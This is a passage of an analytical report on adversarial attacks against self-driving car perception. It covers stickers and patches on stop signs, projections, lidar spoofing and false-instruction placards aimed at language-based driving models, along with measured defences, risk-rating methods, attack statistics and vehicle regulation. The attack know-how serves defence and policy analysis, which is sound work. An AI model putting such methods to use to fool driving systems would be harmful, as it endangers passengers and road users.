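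Designers can make the rule more tolerant of errors. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites proposals to use a network's confidence scores or to look for inconsistencies between sensors. A confidence score may not help against a pattern optimised to produce confident errors. An extra margin of 20 metres would cover the stereo attack but would raise the required distance from 26 to 46 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving blocks traffic.

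They propose redundancy to deal with sensing errors. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can support this target if at least two independent subsystems detect every object. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues found make that independence hard to assume.

### Measured tests of combined defences

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested several safeguards together in simulation. OpenPilot drove at 50 mph towards slower vehicles in six traffic situations. The researchers changed the model's outputs by amounts that earlier patch attacks had caused, rather than placing patches in the scene. They altered the predicted distance to the vehicle ahead, the curvature of the planned path, or both. Without safeguards,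 every attacked run ended in an accident, meaning a collision or a departure from the lane. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs still ended in an accident.

The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented. The command limits block acceleration and braking commands outside a set range.

| Safeguards | Distance attack | Curvature attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
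| Emergency braking on attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking on independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking on independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The difference between 19.2% and 100% follows from how emergency braking works. The system divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. For a car travelling at 50 mph, just under 20 metres behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, this time is about 2.2 seconds, and the car brakes fully. The attack adds 38 metres to the perceived distance at this range, which raises the calculated time to about 6.5 seconds, and the car does not brake at all.

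The researchers specified that the attack could not reach the sensor, so the 100% result shows how valuable an unaffected sensor is, but not how often a sensor would remain unaffected.

Adding safeguards sometimes made things worse. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but adding command limits and independent emergency braking lowered this to 51.7%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues mainly blame emergency braking, which overrides the driver. Their figures suggest the command limits were more to blame, since the driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented only 38.3%. A learned backup controller also caused new accidents. Although it received correct data and prevented nearly all forward collisions in the distance attack, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs.

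None of these simulations included a stop sign, and none of the studies discussed so far tested a patched sign against all six layers. *SoK*, the 2026 review of perception attacks, finds that researchers have developed defences for each sensor separately and focused their testing on components. Curran and colleagues add that papers often present defences as an afterthought to an attack. The six-layer design therefore rests on engineering arguments, and its success rate at a real junction is unknown.

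### Choices after an alarm

After an alarm, the car can ignore one sensor, slow down, hand over to a driver, ask remote staff for help or stop.

A car must know which sensor is wrong before it ignores one. If the camera shows a clear road and the lidar shows an obstacle, either could be under attack, and an attacker might cause the conflict so that the car ignores the sensor that is right. Nguyen and colleagues found that different attacks on their small robots left different traces, which might help a car choose which sensor to ignore. However, forged steering commands left much the same trace as projected lane lines, and ignoring the camera would help only against the projection. Without its camera, a car might creep along a city street for a few metres, but on a motorway it could quickly lose track of the lane markings.

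Slowing down is a sensible first response to the patched stop sign. At 30 km/h the taxi needs about 6 metres to stop instead of 16, and the camera records more frames at close range. But on a motorway, a car that slows to 50 km/h while others drive at 120 km/h becomes an obstacle, and the traffic behind approaches it at about 19 metres per second.

A handover requires someone on board who can drive. If that person needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels about 140 metres at 50 km/h and more than 330 metres at 120 km/h while relying on suspect data. Even a driver who is already watching the road may react too late. In the simulations by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, drivers who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of accidents from the curvature attack, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds.

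Remote staff can often recognise a patched sign in the camera image, because the pattern is designed to fool a model, not a person. They are less useful if the attack has blinded the camera. They also need a connection and time to understand the scene, so on a motorway the car has to act safely before they can respond.

In *AD²*, a safe halt is one possible response to an alarm. Such a stop leads to a minimal risk condition, on the assumption that less movement means less risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of cases in which this assumption failed. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024 several pulled over in Austin during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026 another robotaxi in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal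 shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

These reports show that a stationary car can still endanger people outside it. They do not show that stopping is worse on average, because Tandon and colleagues did not count the stops that prevented harm. None of the reports identifies an attacker as the cause.

On a motorway, the main danger is to the car's own passengers and the people behind it. A driver at 120 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 176 metres to stop, compared with 51 metres at 50 km/h. Reaching the hard shoulder or the next exit is usually better than stopping in a lane, but it requires reliable information about lanes and nearby traffic, which may be in doubt after the alarm. The fallback therefore needs a sensor that the suspected attack does not affect, or at least a recent record of the road ahead.

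### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who wants to stop the car only has to set off one layer that can trigger the fallback. If two layers each raise a false alarm in 10% of cases, at least one does so in 19% of cases when their false alarms are independent, and in 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Independence makes it less likely that both layers miss an attack, but it also makes unnecessary stops more common.

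The deception does not have to be convincing to trigger a cross-sensor alarm. A projected obstacle that the lidar contradicts or a burst of false lidar echoes could do it. An attacker can also target the driving model directly. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a patch on the road made learned driving agents stop in simulation, although it worked against one of them only after the researchers had optimised it for the lighting. Stopping a robotaxi by placing traffic cones around it requires no such optimisation.

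A graded response can make it harder for an attacker to stop a car just by triggering an alarm. After a single alarm, the car slows down and checks a source that the suspected attack cannot reach, such as the map. It stops only if the two sources still conflict and the conflict affects its path. The car also needs a way to move on, because if it stops in front of an adversarial patch, the patch will stay in view. Remote staff could, for example, authorise it to pass slowly.

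An unnecessary stop at the junction delays the taxi by a few seconds, because it should stop there anyway. On a motorway, someone who can set off the alarm from a bridge might leave a car stationary in a fast lane without fooling its perception model.

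## Rating the likelihood and harm of attacks

A developer cannot give every possible attack the same attention. A patch that makes a taxi run a stop sign and a false alarm that leaves it stationary in a fast lane differ in the harm they could do and in the effort they take. There are hardly any statistics on past attacks, but the industry's two rating methods, HARA for malfunctions and TARA for deliberate attacks, do not need them.

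### How HARA rates a hazard

HARA comes from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for failures of electronic systems. An engineer imagines a malfunction in a driving situation and rates it on three scales, which *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) summarises. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction could do harm. Controllability reflects how well the driver or the system could still prevent the harm, and C3 is the worst class.

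The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but for classes above zero, adding the class numbers gives the same result:

S + E + C = 10: ASIL D;  9: ASIL C;  8: ASIL B;  7: ASIL A

Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

If a perception model fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the crash could be fatal (S3), and cars routinely drive behind other vehicles (E4). In a driverless taxi, no driver is there to brake (C3), so the ratings add up to 10 and the hazard gets ASIL D. In a car with an attentive driver, an engineer might choose C2, which gives ASIL C.

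HARA does not estimate how likely the malfunction is. Instead, it assigns an ASIL, which determines how much work the developer must do to make the malfunction unlikely. This suits circuit faults, which become rarer with better components and more testing. More careful development may make an adversarial sticker less effective, but it has little influence on whether someone prints one.

### How TARA rates an attack

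Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The analyst first identifies what needs protection, such as the list of objects that the perception model passes to the planner. The analyst then describes how someone could corrupt it and what damage would follow, and rates the impact of that damage, from negligible to severe, and the feasibility of the attack, from very low to high.

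One method in the standard rates the feasibility of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and window of opportunity that the attacker needs. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for instance through insurance) or retain it.

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies this scheme to 35 papers on camera attacks. It scores impact and feasibility from one to four and classes risk values of four and five as high. The impact score covers safety, operation and whether the attacker can choose the resulting error. Including this last criterion is debatable, because a pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether or not the attacker planned that error.

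The feasibility of an attack can change quickly. Designing a new patch may take machine-learning expertise, a model similar to the car's and weeks of work. Once a working pattern is on the internet, other attackers need only a colour printer. Any feasibility rating made before the pattern was published is then out of date, even though the car has not changed.

### One sticker in both methods

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two methods to rate the risks from five weaknesses of neural networks in a camera-based perception model, used in a car with at least level 3 automation. One of these weaknesses is a lack of robustness, which includes vulnerability to adversarial inputs. In the paper's example, a sticker on a vehicle makes the model detect an empty road, so the car behind does not detect the impending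 collision.

In the HARA part, Pavlitska and colleagues define the hazard as a misclassification that is caused by a crafted input and leads to a crash or a missed detection. They rate controllability as C3 because no driver can take over at level 4 and above. They derive the safety goal that perception models must be robust against manipulation of sensor inputs or the surroundings.

The exposure rating is harder to settle. Suppose a hazard is rated S3 and C3. If exposure means how often the car drives behind another vehicle, it is E4 and the hazard gets ASIL D. If it means how often the car drives behind a vehicle with an adversarial sticker, an analyst might choose E1, which gives ASIL A. E0 would give no ASIL. The first interpretation is closer to the standard, which rates exposure by driving situation. It also fits attacks better, because an attacker who can choose the time and place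 does not have to wait for a rare situation.

The TARA part avoids this difficulty by rating the attacker's effort directly. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the sticker's impact as high, because it could cause a crash, and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close, so the resulting risk is high. The table compares it with some of their other ratings.

| Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Decision |
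|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Reduce: physical robustness, adversarial training |
| Crafted object adds noise to the sensor data | Medium: physical access | High | Reduce: robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images enter the training data | High: easy to inject | High | Reduce: monitor the dataset |
| Implausible object causes a wrong decision | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium | Reduce: plausibility checks |
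| Rapid scene changes slow the model down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium | Reduce: faster model, scheduling |
| Late output affects planning | Low: internal issue | Low | Accept, with monitoring |

Pavlitska and colleagues rate all three robustness threats high and prescribe risk reduction for each. Of the nine threats in their full table, they accept only late output, an internal timing problem with a medium impact. Accepting that threat does not justify accepting a roadside attack that could cause a crash.

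They also do not rate the threats again with the prescribed measures in place. One of the measures for the sticker is adversarial training, which may leave a detector vulnerable to patches it was not trained on. A company that followed the table would still have to work out how much risk remains.

Some of the reasons for the ratings are also questionable. The implausible object gets a low feasibility rating because monitoring could detect it. This assumes the defence works before anyone has tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

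### How much depends on the analyst

Pavlitska and colleagues call their risk levels inherently subjective. The three researchers relied on their own judgement, without incident data or review by a wider group of experts. Rough ratings are adequate for their aim of finding the weaknesses that most need investigation, but are a weaker basis for deciding that a risk is small enough to accept.

Changing one judgement can change the risk rating. Another analyst might rate the sticker's feasibility as low because patterns built without access to a car's model rarely work on that model. The risk would then probably drop from high to medium. A third analyst might rate feasibility as high because anyone can stick something on a parked car.

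Ratings can disagree even within one assessment. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan et al., 2025) scored 42 threats with DREAD, which averages ratings for five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Adversarial visual input" tied with five other threats for the highest score, 3.8. "Tampering with the environment", which includes attacks with printed images, scored only 2.8.

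The two categories overlap heavily, since a printed pattern at the roadside belongs in both. Nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from exploitability and affected users, which Wong Paz and colleagues each rated 4 for adversarial visual input and 1 for tampering with the environment. The method is less precise than the decimal places in its scores suggest, and the table also contains arithmetic errors. For example, one attack on the car's modem has a score of 2.6, although its five ratings average 3.2.

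### Which attacks people are likely to try

A high success rate in an experiment does not mean that anyone will use the attack. Chakraborty and Chen's 2024 report for the University of California, *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a laser attack that works well but needs equipment that costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

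They therefore define "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that someone will use a given type of attack in real life. They collected 56 papers on physical attacks against perception, published from 2017 to 2023, and sorted the attacks into eight categories. Each category gets a score:

Risk(A) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × … × P(A | Rₙ)

Here A is the type of attack and each R is a factor that affects whether an attacker would choose it. Chakraborty and Chen name seven factors: the knowledge the attacker needs, effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. In this first version they scored only deployment, stealth and cost. The rating most favourable to the attacker counts as 1, the middle one as 2/3 and the least favourable as 1/3.

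| Type of attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Printed patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker over the whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projection | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
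| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

A printed image is an ordinary picture of a road object, such as a poster of a person that the car detects as a pedestrian. It ranks first because it is cheap, easy to put up and easy to pass off as an advertisement. A patch scores lower because its noise-like pattern looks more suspicious. A camouflage sticker looks suspicious for the same reason and takes more work to apply.

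The score is useful only for ranking. Taken literally, the formula implies that an attacker is certain to use a printed image. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that only a user study could provide the actual values.

The most important omission is effectiveness, since an attacker has little reason to put up a patch that doesn't work. In the tests on four commercial cars, patterns built on other models hid signs in only 6.67% of cases. If effectiveness were a fourth factor, rated low (1/3) for patches and camouflage stickers and high for 3D objects, patches would drop to 0.22 and camouflage to 0.15, both below 3D objects at 0.33. This shows how easily the order can change, but it is only an illustration, because the commercial tests covered signs and not whole camouflaged vehicles.

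The low transfer rate does not apply to the top-ranked attack, an ordinary photograph of a pedestrian, because the photograph contains no pattern optimised for a particular model. A detector that recognises people well may also recognise the photograph as a person. The car's best protection is a depth check, such as a lidar measurement that shows a flat surface.

The problem with the stealth factor is that some attackers may not care whether anyone notices. Traffic cones are cheap and easy to place, but they would score 0.33 on this scale because anyone can see them. Yet the man in Denver repeatedly used them on robotaxis in full view of the cameras. Stealth matters more to someone who fears punishment or needs the object to stay in place for days.

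### The record of attacks outside research

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) covers leading attacks on a range of driving tasks, not only perception. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it assesses the severity of these attacks and a vehicle's exposure to them, but is not a complete TARA. Such an assessment can identify the tasks that need attention, but does not include deciding what to do about each threat.

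*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how close the evidence comes to real traffic. At level I, the attack has fooled a type of algorithm that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II, the task is relevant to driving, such as classifying signs. At level III, the attack has been shown on a test vehicle or a similar testbed, and at level IV, on a car in ordinary road use.

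Fernández Llorca and colleagues list five examples of attacks with adversarial inputs, four at level II and one at level III. The tests on commercial cars in a car park would also belong at level III. Their list includes some real incidents, such as a Tesla's collision with a truck, but they say that real incidents with vision systems are "generally assumed to be benign", which is weaker than saying that investigators have ruled out an attack. They know of no incident in which someone poisoned a car's training data.

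The most recent official assessment, the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), comes to a similar result. The group brings together the EU's member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its assessment reports that no one had recorded an attack directly targeting the AI systems on board a vehicle by the end of January 2026. The demonstrations it cites all come from researchers. In one, a road sign hidden in an advertisement on a digital billboard made a car with an automated driving function stop in the middle of the road. In another, they deceived the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

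The assessment does include real incidents in other areas, such as cyberattacks that disabled charging stations and thefts of data from manufacturers' cloud systems, so it is less likely that the group simply overlooked attacks on perception. Attackers who want to steal data or extort money gain little from making a vehicle misread a stop sign. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also report that conventional security flaws seem to be more common in practice than attacks on AI models.

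Even so, experts from the member states put attacks by "adversarial techniques" among the 14 top risks, out of 107. These risks all had a critical impact and at least a medium likelihood, and no risk in the assessment scored higher. The experts found such attacks plausible and warned that a large-scale one could easily kill people. They had no recorded cases to go on, so their rating rests on judgement, much like the ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues, though it draws on many more people.

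The group adds that an attack on a car's AI would be difficult to prove and to attribute. An ordinary crash investigation may not look for one. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, police work often ends with a report on the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic offences. A deeper investigation requires data from several devices in the car, often retrieved with special software and the manufacturer's help, and investigators may lack the training for it. They may also mistake a sticker on a sign for vandalism, and a projected image will be gone when they arrive.

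### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a robotaxi company has driven 100 million miles and recorded no attacks. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in m miles is

P(none) = e^(−λm)

The largest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for it gives

λ = ln 20 / m ≈ 3 / m

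The company could therefore say with 95% confidence that its cars face no more than about three attacks per 100 million miles.

An attack rate at that limit could still cause more deaths than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of at most one per billion hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, over which three attacks per 100 million miles would add up to 900. If only one attack in 100 killed someone, there would be nine deaths where the target allows one.

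The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every attack. If it recognises only a share q of them, the clean record limits only the rate of recognised attacks, and the limit for all attacks becomes

λ ≈ 3 / (q·m)

The limit rises from three to 30 per 100 million miles if the company recognises one attack in ten, and to 300 if it recognises one in 100. The record gives no useful limit if q, the fraction of attacks the company recognises, is unknown.

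An attacker has good reason to keep q low, because a pattern that nobody notices stays in place and does not lead to prosecution. Unsuccessful attempts probably go unrecorded too. If a car stops correctly at a patched sign, there is no incident to investigate, even though the patch is evidence that someone is attempting attacks.

The company could estimate q by having an independent team place harmless test patterns along its routes without telling the staff who review incidents. If the staff found 40 of 100 patterns, q would be about 0.4 and the limit would be 7.5 attacks per 100 million miles. This limit may still be too low, because a real attacker might hide the patterns better than the testers do.

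The assumption of a constant rate is harder to fix, because attacks depend on what people want and know. Suppose nobody has a working attack pattern while the company drives its first 100 million miles, so the attack rate is zero. Then someone publishes a pattern, and the rate rises to 20 per 100 million miles. The limit of three per 100 million miles, which was sound for the period when the company collected its data, no longer holds once the pattern is published.

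Attacks also come in clusters, because someone who has succeeded once may attack again. If every attacker struck 30 times, roughly as the man in Denver did, a record with no attacks would put the upper limit at about three attackers, and therefore about 90 attacks, per 100 million miles.

The number of miles driven is a poor measure of how much testing by attackers a fleet has withstood. A fleet may drive a million miles on quiet roads without meeting anyone who has a motive to interfere, but could meet several such people in the few days after an unpopular launch. A larger fleet is also a more rewarding target, because one pattern could work on thousands of cars.

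## What standards and vehicle law require

A manufacturer may still be allowed to sell a car after rating an adversarial sticker as a high risk. The evidence it must provide, and who receives it, depend on the standards it follows and the country where it sells. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and the evidence usually goes to a customer or an assessor. The EU uses type approval, which requires a manufacturer to get approval from a public authority before selling a new model. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

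### Standards for safety and for security

ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a worn sign, that turn a weakness in a sensor or model into dangerous behaviour. They then improve the design and test it until they have good reason to believe that the remaining hazardous situations, including ones nobody has thought of, are rare enough.

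This describes a fooled perception model well, but the standard's scope excludes cybersecurity threats. Suppose a strip of black tape on a stop sign makes the model classify the sign as a speed limit. If the tape is left over from a poster, it is a triggering condition that the developer has to address. If someone computed where to stick it, the developer can argue that it is a security matter, even though the model's weakness is the same.

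ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard that sets out TARA, was published in 2021. It lets developers treat the perception model's output as an asset to protect, but it does not specifically require them to assess adversarial inputs, and it sets no general threshold for acceptable risk.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, a type of document ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO published it in December 2024, although Pavlitska and colleagues date it to 2022 in their table of standards. They consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. The specification lists robustness among the properties a model needs, and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data). This gives a safety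 team a good reason to test with attacked images, but leaves the choice of attacks to the team.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), requires a developer to write a safety case for an autonomous product and have the case independently assessed. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge. This makes it the most direct of these standards on the subject, but it sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and US federal law does not require manufacturers to follow it.

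### Is a sticker on a sign a cyber threat?

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity outside the United States. It was issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. According to the British approval authority's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation's requirements can be closely mapped to ISO/SAE 21434.

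A manufacturer must first show the authority that it has a system for managing cybersecurity, from development until the last vehicle of a type is off the road. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then submits a risk assessment, its protective measures and test results. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, and it must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive or the measures are not proportionate. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work.

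The regulation imposes these duties for a sticker only if it counts as a cyber threat. If it does, once researchers published a pattern that fooled a car's sign recognition, the manufacturer would have to assess it and, if it needed a response, reduce the risk within a reasonable time, even in cars it had sold years earlier.

The regulation's wording supports both readings. It defines cybersecurity as protection against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a stop sign touches no component of the car. However, the same definition also protects the vehicle's functions, which the sticker disrupts, and a "threat" is any potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or a person. The risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk" besides the threats listed in Annex 5.

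Most of that list concerns servers, messages, software updates and stored data. It does not mention altered signs, adversarial patches or inputs designed to fool a model. Three entries come close:

- **Spoofed messages (4.1).** The examples are messages from other vehicles and from navigation satellites.
- **Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" (16.3).** This could cover a laser aimed at a lidar, although the entry stands under the heading of external connectivity.
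- **Manipulation of the information a sensor collects (32.1).** The example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox.

The magnet is the best argument for the broad reading because, like a sticker, it changes what a sensor measures without altering code or forging a message. But the attacker holds the magnet against the car, and the entry is about physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems. That description covers tape over a camera lens but hardly a sign 40 metres away.

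The protective measures that Annex 5 assigns to these entries would not help against a sticker. They are meant to verify that messages are authentic, secure systems with remote access and prevent unauthorised access. A stop sign has no digital signature that a car could verify. An entry on tampering with monitoring systems does suggest comparing data from different sources, as a cross-sensor check does. If the listed measures are not sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer still has to find another measure.

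On balance, the regulation mainly covers electronic interfaces, and a sticker falls under it only through the phrase "any other relevant risk". A careful manufacturer would include stickers, but another could cite the definition and the list to justify leaving them out. The authority might never notice the omission, because its tests check whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. By contrast, in the EU's own 2026 risk assessment, experts from the member states placed adversarial techniques among the top risks.

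The wording could be made clearer. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, a supplement in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats, but the examples are still all electronic. The participating countries might not need another amendment to fix this. Approval authorities must share their assessment criteria, and if they disagree, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. An interpretation that named altered signs would settle whether the rules cover them.

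### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, explains that both contain the same technical requirements but differ in how countries apply them. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for type approval that other participating countries recognise. The second set, a global technical regulation, is for countries to write into their own law, and they may let manufacturers certify themselves. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), neither automatically allows driverless cars on the road, because individual states still issue the approvals.

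Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft. Participating countries have six months from that date to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

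The central duty is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to a summary of the January draft in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The human-driver benchmark is demanding for adversarial inputs. A competent driver recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it and stops, so a car that drives through falls short. The benchmark is more lenient towards a car that brakes for a convincing projection of a pedestrian, because a human driver might brake too.

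Manufacturers have to support their claim with a safety case and with tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, authorities can check whether manufacturers meet the draft's requirements by reviewing these documents and possibly running their own tests. After a vehicle goes into service, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences and periodically report on broader trends.

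The rules set few fixed pass marks. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that they prescribe no single performance threshold. This makes sense for systems that differ so much, but it means that how closely a vehicle's resistance to attack is examined depends on the manufacturer's safety case and its assessor.

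The rules seem to leave deliberate manipulation largely to existing cybersecurity law. AUTOCRYPT says they treat cybersecurity consistently with Regulation No. 155 and with No. 156, which covers software updates. If so, the definition and list in No. 155 again determine whether a sticker counts as a cyber threat. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk may still cover the sticker, since the car is just as dangerous whoever put it there.

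Much will depend on a guidance document that explains how to apply the rules. It goes to the World Forum in November 2026 and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance cannot add obligations, but several proposals for its wording would affect how authorities treat attacks.

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the engineering association SAE has proposed that a performance problem that appears after a car goes into service should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. That test works for a sensor that fails in heavy rain, but an attack that nobody has recorded has an observed frequency of zero, however severe it would be. For attacks, an analysis of feasibility would make more sense.

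A second proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, not just a compromised unit. This is broader because a threat would be reportable even without a successful break-in. But the wording still focuses on the control unit, which an adversarial sticker leaves intact. Manufacturers would have to report a serious crash caused by the sticker anyway, though not necessarily as an attack.

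A third proposal would require the driving system to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents, such as the police. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed guidance includes written signs among these instructions. A developer therefore cannot protect a language-based driving model simply by training it to ignore all text other than standard road signs. Either the car or the people supporting it must distinguish a police officer's placard from an attacker's. The proposal would let manufacturers rely on remote intervention, which may be the safer choice until models can make this distinction reliably.

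### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The words "where appropriate" leave developers some discretion.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars. Article 2 exempts AI systems in products covered by certain older laws from nearly all of the Act, and those laws include the EU's type-approval rules for motor vehicles. For these products, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further technical rules. Manufacturers have no such obligation, and taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore overstate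 the Act's effect on type-approved cars when they describe automated driving as a high-risk application for which the Act mandates robustness.

The indirect route could still matter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how the EU approves fully automated vehicles, rests on one of the exempted laws. If the Commission revises the regulation, it could add a duty to test against adversarial inputs. Until then, the result is somewhat odd, because Article 15 will apply directly to an AI system that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, which is high-risk under the Act, but not to the model in a car that reads the traffic lights. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers should check the exemption against the current text.

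### The United States

No American authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces those standards and investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports notes that "unreasonable risk" is already the legal standard in defect investigations. NHTSA could therefore treat a car's vulnerability to an adversarial sticker as a defect, but probably only after an incident or a convincing demonstration.

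The United States does not have to copy the new UN rules, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in its position are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global technical regulation, and to explain in writing if they cannot. Consumer Reports supports a safety case in principle but warns that, without independent assessment, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system was safe enough. This is especially concerning for adversarial inputs, because designers have often overestimated their own defences.

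The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA continued to pursue regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also wants to extend its incident reporting for automated and level 2 systems by three years, with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports has asked for more detail, including whether a car sought a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff helped. These details could help investigators notice an attack that ended without a crash.

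### Attacks that fall between the duties

The table applies these rules to five attacks and, for comparison, a forged message. The classifications are interpretations, since authorities have not settled most of these cases.

| Attack | Safety duties | Cybersecurity duties | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Cover worn or vandalised signs, but doubtful for an optimised pattern | Only as "any other relevant risk" | Manufacturer, road authority |
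| Tape over a camera lens | Cover a dirty or blocked lens | Probably, as sensor manipulation | Manufacturer, owner or fleet operator |
| False lidar echoes | Cover accidental interference | Probably, as sensor interference | Manufacturer, lidar supplier |
| Placard with a false instruction | Require a response to genuine instructions | Only as "any other relevant risk" | Manufacturer, remote staff |
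| Traffic cones around a robotaxi | Stopping is correct, but the car should not disrupt traffic unreasonably | Hardly, because no electronic system is attacked | Fleet operator, police |
| Forged message from another vehicle | Cover the crash it might cause | Yes, named in the list | Manufacturer |

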